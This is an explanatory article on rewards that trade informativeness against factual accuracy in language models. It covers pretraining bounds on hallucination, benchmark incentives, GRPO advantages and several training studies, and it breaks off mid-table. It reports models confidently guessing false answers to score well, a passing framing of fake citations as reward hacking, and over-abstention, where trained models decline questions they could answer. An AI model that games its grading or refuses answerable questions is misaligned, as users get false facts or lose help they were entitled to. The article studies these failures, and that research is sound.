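# Rewards that balance informative answers against factual accuracy in language models

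## What hallucination is and why training rewards guessing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are true. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces, such as an invented court case, a nonexistent book, or a wrong date of birth. Developers can train a model against such statements with a reward, a number that the model is trained to maximize on average. Choosing the reward is difficult because a model scores best by guessing if the reward gives credit only for correct answers, but if errors are penalized heavily enough, it scores best by declining to answer or by answering so vaguely that it can hardly be wrong. Researchers have proposed many rewards meant to avoid both outcomes. Some borrow from information theory and others rely on an estimate of the model's uncertainty,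 but none has become standard.

For the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true but not very useful, and "I don't know" would have avoided an error but given the asker no information about the date.

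Informativeness is how much an answer, if true, narrows down the possibilities the asker had in mind. An exact date is more informative than a season, and a season is more informative than "I don't know", but the more informative answers are also more likely to be wrong. Abstention means declining to answer. Over-abstention means declining questions the model could have answered correctly, and it's the failure that a reward against hallucination most easily causes.

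### From probabilities to rewards

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.1 after "Kalai was born on", and then gives "September" a probability of 0.2 after "30", it will write "30 September" 2% of the time. Nothing in this procedure marks a phrase as a guess, so a date with a probability of 2% is worded the same way as a date with a probability of 98%.

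Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits these probabilities to a huge body of text. The loss on each text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that text, and training lowers the average loss (the cross-entropy). This pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, where sentences are not labelled as true or false.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, and much of it uses reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. For a factual question, the simplest score is a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

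Several of the rewards proposed against hallucination run on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second model, typically of about the same size, to estimate how good a score to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each answer with others to the same question. It samples *G* answers, obtains their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes an advantage for each:

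$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the process stable. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers per question. For the first of their two models, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format.

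Suppose GRPO draws eight samples for the birthday question, and they contain one correct date, five wrong dates and two replies of "I don't know". Under the binary reward, the group's mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.33. The correct date gets an advantage of +2.65. The wrong dates and the abstentions all get −0.38, so training penalizes an honest "I don't know" as much as a false date. If all eight samples fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) describes how the training signal fades in groups with identical rewards, which are common when questions are far too hard or far too easy. Under a binary reward, an abstention's advantage is therefore zero at best.

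The GRPO formula doesn't depend on what the rewards measure, which makes it convenient for experiments with new rewards. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) relies on this to compute separate advantages for different reward signals from the same group of answers.

### Measures of uncertainty

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. For possibilities with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

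$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit (with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because the result is seldom a surprise. Someone with no idea of a person's birthday faces 365 equally likely days, or about 8.5 bits. Semantic entropy applies the same formula to the distinct meanings among a model's sampled answers, so that two wordings of one date count once.

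Information gain is the fall in uncertainty about an answer after new evidence. If the asker learns that the birthday is in autumn, about 91 days remain possible. The entropy drops to 6.5 bits, a gain of 2 bits. Learning the exact date would give a gain of all 8.5 bits. Information gain can also be negative. If someone is 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer and then reads something that leaves them 50% sure, their entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

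Mutual information is the average information gain over all the possible evidence, and it can't fall below zero. Suppose a friend looks at a hidden fair coin and reports the result correctly nine times in ten. Your uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report and the coin share 0.53 bits of mutual information. If the friend reports at random, the mutual information is zero.

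A language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model gets seven of ten answers right at 90% confidence and five of ten right at 50% confidence, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so its ECE is 0.1.

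AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it depends only on how the confidences are ordered, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. A good ECE doesn't imply a good AUROC. A model that is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

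### Why pretraining produces false statements

In April 2026, *Nature* published *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the birthday preprint. The paper explains hallucination in two steps: pretraining creates false statements even when the data contain none, and the usual way of grading models then discourages removing them.

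The first step rests on a theorem that links writing to sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training data and half drawn evenly from all the plausible false ones, and the task of telling the two kinds apart. Any language model can do this sorting: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and reject it otherwise. The theorem then bounds the share of the model's own output that is false (err) by the share of the pile that it missorts (err<sub>iiv</sub>, for "is it valid"):

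$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training data give to the statements above the cut-off. A model that can't tell true from false will therefore produce falsehoods at about twice its rate of sorting errors, unless its probabilities differ greatly from those in the data.

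Both corrections are usually small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ is usually small because pretraining lowers cross-entropy, and if the model gave the statements above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower it further.

The factor of two comes from the two ways of missorting a statement. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability of at least 1/|E| in the model's output but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the pile. The true statements that the model rejects had some total probability in the training data, so a calibrated model has to put about the same total probability on statements below the cut-off. The few true statements below the cut-off can account for almost none of it, so the rest goes to false ones.

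A model can learn grammar and spelling from more data because they follow patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays don't. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the sightings on a birdwatcher's list are of species that occur on it only once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of species not on the list. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound also subtracts terms that shrink as the data grow. These total about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, which would lower the 20% bound to about 8%, and about 2 points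 with a hundred million.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time, and varied how often each fact recurred. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Hallucination rose only half as fast because miscalibration was also increasing. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%. Repetition makes the model overconfident about facts it has learned well, so in this case worse calibration led to fewer false statements.

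Rare facts don't account for every hallucination. References to books and articles tend to appear in many places, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the singleton bound. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, probably because it receives the word as a few tokens and not as letters. Models also repeat common misconceptions from their data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not come from a guess. This matters for any reward that depends on uncertainty, since a model may be highly confident in a popular myth.

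OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists the inevitability of hallucination among the misconceptions, because a model can abstain. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, seems to disagree in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, where he says hallucinations are "inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two statements are compatible because Vempala's is about calibrated models. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a model that only outputs "I don't know". It never errs, and its δ is close to 1, so the theorem permits it. A model that matches the statistics of its data must make things up. Post-training can break that match, but it may not reward the model for doing so.

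### Why grading favours a guess

Binary grading rewards guessing because it gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues show that whatever a model believes about the right answer, some guess has an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never optimal. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an unhelpful abstention may get 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

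Ranking models by accuracy can favor the one that guesses more, as results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points and its error rate by about 56, so only about one in ten of the added answers was right, and it had mostly been right to decline those questions.

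Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores. This is a claim about industry incentives, and the article offers no measurements to support it. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide evidence about training itself in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They tested models on mathematical problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement finetuning could cut the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training mix, most of the appropriate refusals came back, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

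Training can make a language model more or less likely to answer "I don't know", as Shi and colleagues found, and GPT-5-mini gave some form of that answer on most of SimpleQA. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that no reward can stop a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, from guessing. It argues that a transformer must always generate a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one. But "I don't know" is itself a continuation, so a transformer can produce it instead of a guess. Whether it does so on the right questions is a fair but separate concern.

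A more serious gap, noted in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that the incentive account doesn't test how much hallucination comes from the model lacking the fact and how much comes from grading that rewards it for answering anyway. How much hallucination a better reward could remove depends on that split.

### Open rubrics

To reduce hallucination, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how models are evaluated. Teachers have long taken marks off for wrong answers to discourage guessing, and some hallucination benchmarks do the same. But the right penalty varies, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong load limit for an elevator could kill someone. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be. An open rubric states the scoring in the question. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should answer only when it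 is more than 75% likely to be right, and if abstaining earns nothing, it should always answer. Kalai and colleagues want such rubrics added to the mainstream benchmarks because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on four frontier models to find which scoring systems would make a developer want to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the mean score on SimpleQA without the method and then with it.

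| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Errors cost 1, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Errors cost 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

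The method lowers every model's score under plain accuracy and raises it under both open rubrics, which are stated to the model. A penalty for errors favours the method even when the model isn't told about it (second column), so the gain at that setting comes from the penalty, not from stating it. Stating the rubric adds control, and three of the four models gain noticeably just from being told the stakes, with GPT-5 going from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. The gains under stated accuracy come from a different method. Abstaining earns nothing there, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

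With harsher stated penalties of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the method. They would have done better by declining every question, so they must have answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the stated threshold. Evidently, telling a model the penalty for an error isn't enough to make it act on that information.

The experiment didn't train any models, so it doesn't establish that training on open rubrics would reduce hallucination. Users also rarely attach a scoring scheme to a question, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model must still judge for itself how much a mistake would matter. The three outcomes of correct, wrong and abstained also leave out partially informative answers such as "sometime in autumn", which is true and provides about 2 bits of information.

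The most direct way to apply the idea in training is to keep the answer key and change the reward for errors or abstentions. Other rewards measure the content of the answer, the model's stated confidence, the spread of its sampled answers, the effect of a piece of evidence on its uncertainty, or its agreement with other models.

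## How a reward can count the information in an answer

Binary grading gives all correct answers the same credit, whether they name a day or only a season. A reward can tell them apart by counting bits. If a true answer leaves a fraction *m* of the asker's possibilities open, it carries

$$b = \log_2 \frac{1}{m}$$

bits. For a birthday, that gives 2 bits for "sometime in autumn" and 8.5 for an exact date, as before, with 3.6 for the month and none for "I don't know". These are the bits that the asker gains from the answer, which are separate from anything the model learns by searching before it writes.

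The reward must count these bits only when the answer is true. If it also counted them for false answers, any exact date would add 8.5 bits, and training would push the model to give an exact date whether or not that date was likely to be correct.

The count also depends on the prior, meaning the possibilities the asker had in mind and how likely each one seemed. When the possibilities aren't equally likely, *m* is the total prior probability of those that remain. If the asker already knows the birthday is in autumn, "autumn" carries no information and "September" carries 1.6 bits instead of 3.6.

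### The birthday example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Someone asks a model for a birthday, and the model is 30% sure of the exact day and 70% sure of the month. A true answer earns its bits, a false one costs *L* bits, and abstaining earns 0. The expected rewards are

$$\text{day: } 0.3 \times 8.512 - 0.7L = 2.554 - 0.7L$$

$$\text{month: } 0.7 \times 3.585 - 0.3L = 2.509 - 0.3L$$

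The day is the best answer when *L* is below about 0.11, and the month is best when *L* is between about 0.11 and about 8.4. Above that, the model should abstain.

| Cost of a false answer (*L*) | Day | Month | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.51 | 0 | Day |
| 1 | 1.85 | 2.21 | 0 | Month |
| 10 | −4.45 | −0.49 | 0 | Abstain |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the best choice is a date that has a 70% chance of being wrong, so rewarding only true bits does not stop guessing. Even a model that knows nothing about the birthday can gain reward by naming, say, a four-month stretch of the year. It will be right a third of the time and receive 1.6 bits when it is, an average of about 0.5 bits. A penalty of about 1.44 bits (1/ln 2) for a wrong answer is enough to make every such blind guess worth less than abstaining, however wide or narrow the guess.

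If an answer carries *b* bits of information and has probability *p* of being true, and a false answer is penalized by *L*, the expected reward is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which equals *p*(*b* + *L*) − *L*. The model should therefore choose the answer with the highest *p*(*b* + *L*). Abstaining can be treated as an answer that is certain to be true and carries no bits, so its reward is zero.

In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues arrived at an equivalent rule for image recognition in *Hedging Your Bets*. Their classifier could label a photograph "kangaroo", "mammal" or "animal", and it could always be right by answering "entity". They rewarded a correct label with its information in bits, gave a wrong label nothing, and required a minimum accuracy, such as 90% or 99%. The solution is to pick the label with the highest *p*(*b* + λ), using a binary search to find the λ that just meets the required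 accuracy. λ has the same role as *L*, so a developer who doesn't know how heavily to penalize errors can set an acceptable error rate instead. Deng and colleagues tested the method on up to 10,000 categories, for which the best conventional classifier at the time was right on 16.7% of images, and reported large improvements over simpler ways of hedging.

Their classifier had a fixed tree of labels and a probability for each label. A language model writing free text has neither, so researchers who apply the idea to language models have to build a tree or do without one.

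### Levels of detail in place of bits

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, grades each answer as truthful or not and as informative or not. The joint score is the share of answers that are both. "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative, so a model can't get a good joint score by declining to answer. The score is crude, though, because a vague answer that counts as informative earns as much as a precise one.

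Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, introduced a scale with several levels. They asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong but have the right year, so the model apparently had partial knowledge that ordinary grading would not credit. Their benchmark, GRANOLA, has 12,452 questions, each with correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. The levels need only this ordering, not a prior. An answer that matches level *i* gets an informativeness score of $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, where λ sets how quickly credit falls for coarser answers.

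Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, turned such levels into a reward, in a method they call informativeness alignment. "Barack Obama was born in the United States" is true, but "Honolulu" is more informative and the name of the hospital more informative still. If level 1 is the most informative, the reward for an answer is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{j} & \text{if it is correct at level } j \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

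Naming the hospital earns 1, naming Honolulu earns 0.71 and naming the United States earns 0.58. A model that is 95% sure of the country should name the hospital only if it is at least 75% sure of the hospital. In the birthday example, with the day as level 1 and the month as level 2, this reward would favour giving the month.

The weights depend on how finely the dataset divides the answers. If the dataset listed "Hawaii" as a separate level between Honolulu and the United States, the reward for "United States" would drop from 0.58 to 0.50, although the answer would be just as informative.

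The training data are 3,000 questions, 1,000 each from GRANOLA, QAMPARI and RoMEQA. Questions in the last two have lists of answers, so a single correct item is the lowest level and the full list is the highest. In the first stage of training, "structure tuning", the model answers each question and then trains on an answer one level more informative if it was right, or on "I don't know" if it was wrong. The second stage uses the reward. Cohen and colleagues tried Proximal Policy Optimization on their smallest model and saw no significant difference from direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs less compute and learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so they used DPO for the larger models. Standard DPO uses only which answer in a pair is better, so the results for the larger models are evidence for the ordering of the outcomes but provide little evidence about the exact values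 1/√*j* and −1.

The trained models were Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On GRANOLA's test questions, training with the reward raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. Plain fine-tuning on the most informative answers reached 71.5% and 58.0. On QAMPARI, the model listed 17.4% of the correct items, up from 8.9% before training, compared with 12.9% after plain fine-tuning. The two methods tied on RoMEQA.

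They also tested the models on five other benchmarks. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama as percentages of all questions, calculated from the published precision (the share of attempted answers that are right) and recall (the share of all questions answered correctly). The original model counts as never abstaining.

| Benchmark | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined, after |
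|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5 → 47.2 | 46.5 → 20.1 | 32.7 |
| PopQA | 38.5 → 35.9 | 61.5 → 18.9 | 45.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 34.9 → 26.2 | 65.1 → 17.9 | 55.9 |
| Natural Questions | 28.9 → 21.5 | 71.1 → 13.3 | 65.2 |
| PIQA | 80.2 → 75.1 | 19.8 → 11.3 | 13.6 |

Wrong answers fell far more than right ones. But on TruthfulQA and Natural Questions the model lost about a quarter of its right answers, which is substantial over-abstention even if some of those were lucky guesses.

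The baselines included prompts that asked for informative answers or abstention, eight worked examples in the prompt, a threshold on the probability of the first token, and semantic entropy. Cohen and colleagues report that their method had the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on every benchmark. But in their results for the 8-billion-parameter model, the worked examples scored higher on TruthfulQA, 37.2 to 36.4, and the method beat simple prompting on Natural Questions by only 0.1. The method's clearest advantage is in precision.

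Part of that gain comes from structure tuning. Without it, precision on TriviaQA fell from 70.1% to 59.5%, while removing the reward stage lowered precision to 57.1%. The reward may also have taught the models to write more. In a sample of 200 errors by the trained model, the original model had also been wrong on 84% of the questions. In another 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's, and the researchers suspect that this model had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

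### Setting the required accuracy in advance

In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed conformal factuality, which sets the error rate in advance and lets the amount of information vary. Their method breaks an answer into claims and removes the least certain ones until the rest is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It finds the cut-off using a calibration set of examples whose correct answers are known. The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the calibration set, but not for each answer separately.

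In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out that removing claims works poorly for short answers, because deleting the only claim leaves nothing. They make the claim vaguer instead. For each question, they sampled 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and grouped them by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added similar ones to form larger and larger sets, and had GPT-4o write a claim that covered each set. Calibration then determined how large a set was needed for a given accuracy. On held-out questions, the accuracy fell within the guaranteed range.

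They also fine-tuned the Llama model on 3,770 of these rewrites to adjust a claim to a requested confidence without all the sampling. The fine-tuned model left "The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776" unchanged at every confidence level they show. It changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994", and at a higher confidence level to "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The last version is hard to get wrong but has almost no content. Detecting this problem requires measuring the information that remains as well as accuracy.

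In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) measure how much information an answer retains when its doubtful claims are made vaguer. A model states its confidence in each claim of a long answer and writes vaguer versions of the doubtful ones, such as "born in Poland" and "born in Europe" for "born in Warsaw". The method keeps the most specific version above a confidence threshold. They compared this with deleting the doubtful claims, using five models. Averaged over the amounts of retained information that both methods reached, making claims vaguer gave a share of false claims about 21% lower than deleting them on biographies and 13% lower on questions from other subjects. The strictest settings still produced some empty statements, such as "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult" in a biography of the film director George Cukor. The share of false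 claims in that biography fell from 70% to 17%, but only 18% of the information survived.

In *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user asks a question and sets a number *c*, the share of the facts in the answer that must be correct. The model should give as much information as it can while meeting that target. It is trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward, but the objective is still to balance informativeness against accuracy.

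To make the examples, the researchers had Mistral-7B write biographies of 500 people and GPT-4 split each biography into single facts. They measured Mistral's confidence in each fact by the probability it gave to "True" when asked to judge the fact true or false. They removed the facts with the lowest confidence until the share of correct facts, checked against Wikipedia, reached the target *c*, and GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 0.1 to 1.0 produced 3,302 training examples from 450 people, and the other 50 people were kept for validation. The test used 183 more people and compared the trained model with the original one, with and without the target in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of biographies that met the target.

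| Method | *c* = 0.8 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no target in the prompt | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained model, target in the prompt | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Stating the accuracy target had no effect on the original model. Training helped most at the strictest target, but the trained model still missed the target in more than three-quarters of its biographies at every level. A biography with no errors also meets a target of 80%, so a user who needs 80% accuracy would do better to ask for 100%, which succeeds at least 23.6% of the time instead of 18.7%. The model evidently learned to be more careful when asked for more accuracy, but it did not learn what level of accuracy each target requires.

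Gong and colleagues found that the trained model gave slightly more facts than the original at the same level of factuality. They define informativeness as the number of correct facts relative to the length of the output in their introduction, but as the number of all facts, "whether correct or not", in their section on metrics. Under the second definition, an invented fact raises the informativeness score. Rewarding only true answers avoids this problem. Both definitions also count "was a person" and an exact date of birth as one fact each.

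### Usefulness, trivia and the missing prior

Bits measure how far an answer narrows the possibilities, not how much it helps. "The 30th of some month" leaves 11 possible days of the year and carries about 5 bits, compared with 3.6 for "September". Someone deciding when to buy a birthday present would still rather know the month. A reward could score usefulness directly, but that would require information about what the asker plans to do with the answer.

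Some evidence suggests that people accept losing detail when that removes errors. In the study by Goren and colleagues, human and AI judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though the preference varied between models. When judges preferred GPT-5.2's original answer, the two versions were often about equally correct, and the original had more detail or a clearer structure.

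Trivia can also carry many bits. When Yona and colleagues built coarser answers for GRANOLA, they wanted "an Indian poet" as an alternative to the name Michael Madhusudan Dutta. His shoe size would also have helped identify him, but it is irrelevant to a question about a translator. To avoid such answers, they used short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. These descriptions usually mention what a person is known for. A reward that added up the bits in a long biography would have no such filter, so the exact dates of minor events could earn more than an explanation of why the person matters.

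The hardest quantity to obtain is the prior. For a birthday, 365 equally likely days is a reasonable approximation, but most questions don't come with a list of possible answers. Goren and colleagues estimate one from Wikidata. If *E* is the set of all people and $E_c$ the set of people for whom a claim is true, they score its information as

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Because fewer people were born in London, "Alan Turing was born in London" is more informative than "Alan Turing was born in England". The first statement carries 9.2 bits and scores 0.39, while the second carries 6.5 bits and scores 0.28. Someone who already knows that Turing was born in England gains only 2.7 bits from learning that he was born in London.

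The formula treats everyone in the database as equally likely, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification, and the counts are unreliable. For 500 claims, they compared the scores with scores based on counts that an AI agent found by searching the web. The correlation was 0.75, but the average error was 0.135, which is more than the difference in score between London and England. A human's estimates for 100 of the claims agreed almost exactly with the agent's, so most of the error probably comes from the Wikidata counts. The scores may be good enough to compare methods over thousands of claims, but they are too noisy to decide reliably which of two similar answers should get the higher reward.

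Another approach is to write down the prior, meaning what the asker is assumed to know already. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists statements that are true of almost anyone who might be the subject of a biography, such as "is a person", "breathes" and "is famous". It weights each claim by −log *P*, where *P* is the probability of the claim given the list, so a claim that follows from the list gets a weight near zero. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed this for evaluation, after finding that models could get more than 80% of their claims verified by repeating obvious facts. The list makes the prior explicit, but *P* still comes from another language model. If developers used the weight as a reward, a model could earn more by finding true but trivial statements to which the other model wrongly assigns a low probability.

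## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for "I don't know"

The simplest reward that discourages guessing gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for an error. It ignores how informative an answer is, so it is the reward from the birthday example with *b* = 1 for every answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is

$$p - (1-p)L = (1+L)p - L$$

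Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty *L* | Answer if *p* exceeds | Expected reward at *p* = 0.6 | Expected reward at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With *L* = 0 this is the binary reward, under which any guess is worth making.

A developer can also score errors as 0 and give credit for "I don't know". Adding *L* to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + *L* gives 1 for a correct answer, *L*/(1 + *L*) for abstaining and 0 for an error. A credit of 0.9 for abstaining therefore sets the same threshold as a penalty of 9. GRPO treats the two versions identically, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change its advantages.

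In the group of eight answers to the birthday question, the binary reward gave the five wrong dates and the two abstentions the same advantage. With *L* = 1, the mean reward is −0.5, and the advantages are +2.12 for the correct date, +0.71 for each abstention and −0.71 for each wrong date. If correct answers outnumbered wrong ones, the mean would be above zero and abstaining would have a negative advantage. This reward therefore encourages the model to abstain only on questions it gets wrong more often than right.

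### Training with a penalty of 1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with *L* = 1 to train Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. They tested the models on CRAG and three benchmarks not used in training (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, as percentages of all questions. The models declined to answer the rest.

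| Model and setting | Original, right / wrong | Binary reward, right / wrong | *L* = 1, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

The binary reward gave the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. Using the penalty instead removed three to eight wrong answers for every right answer lost. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model trained with the penalty declined to answer 84.5% and got 15.5% wrong, while the model trained with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong.

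The trained models still answered some questions they should have declined. On MuSiQue without documents, Llama answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, so about a third of its answers were right, although the threshold at *L* = 1 is 50%. Both models gave more wrong answers than right on MuSiQue, with or without documents, and would have received a higher reward by declining every question.

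Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstentions with −0.5 or 0.5, which moves the confidence threshold for answering to 25% or 75%. Llama's abstention rate on CRAG with documents was 15.4% at −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5. They concluded that 0 is best because it gave the largest difference between the percentages of right and wrong answers. But that measure also counts abstentions as 0. If each abstention counted as 0.5, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2, so the comparison doesn't settle which credit is best.

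### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation to train a separate model for each of several penalties for wrong answers. They started with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The model trained with no penalty (*L* = 0) was right on 84% of puzzles. The models trained with penalties of 1 and 2 declined to answer 15–30% of puzzles and were right on 95–99% of those they answered.

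The trade-off was less favourable with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The middle three columns of the table are percentages of all problems.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered problems |
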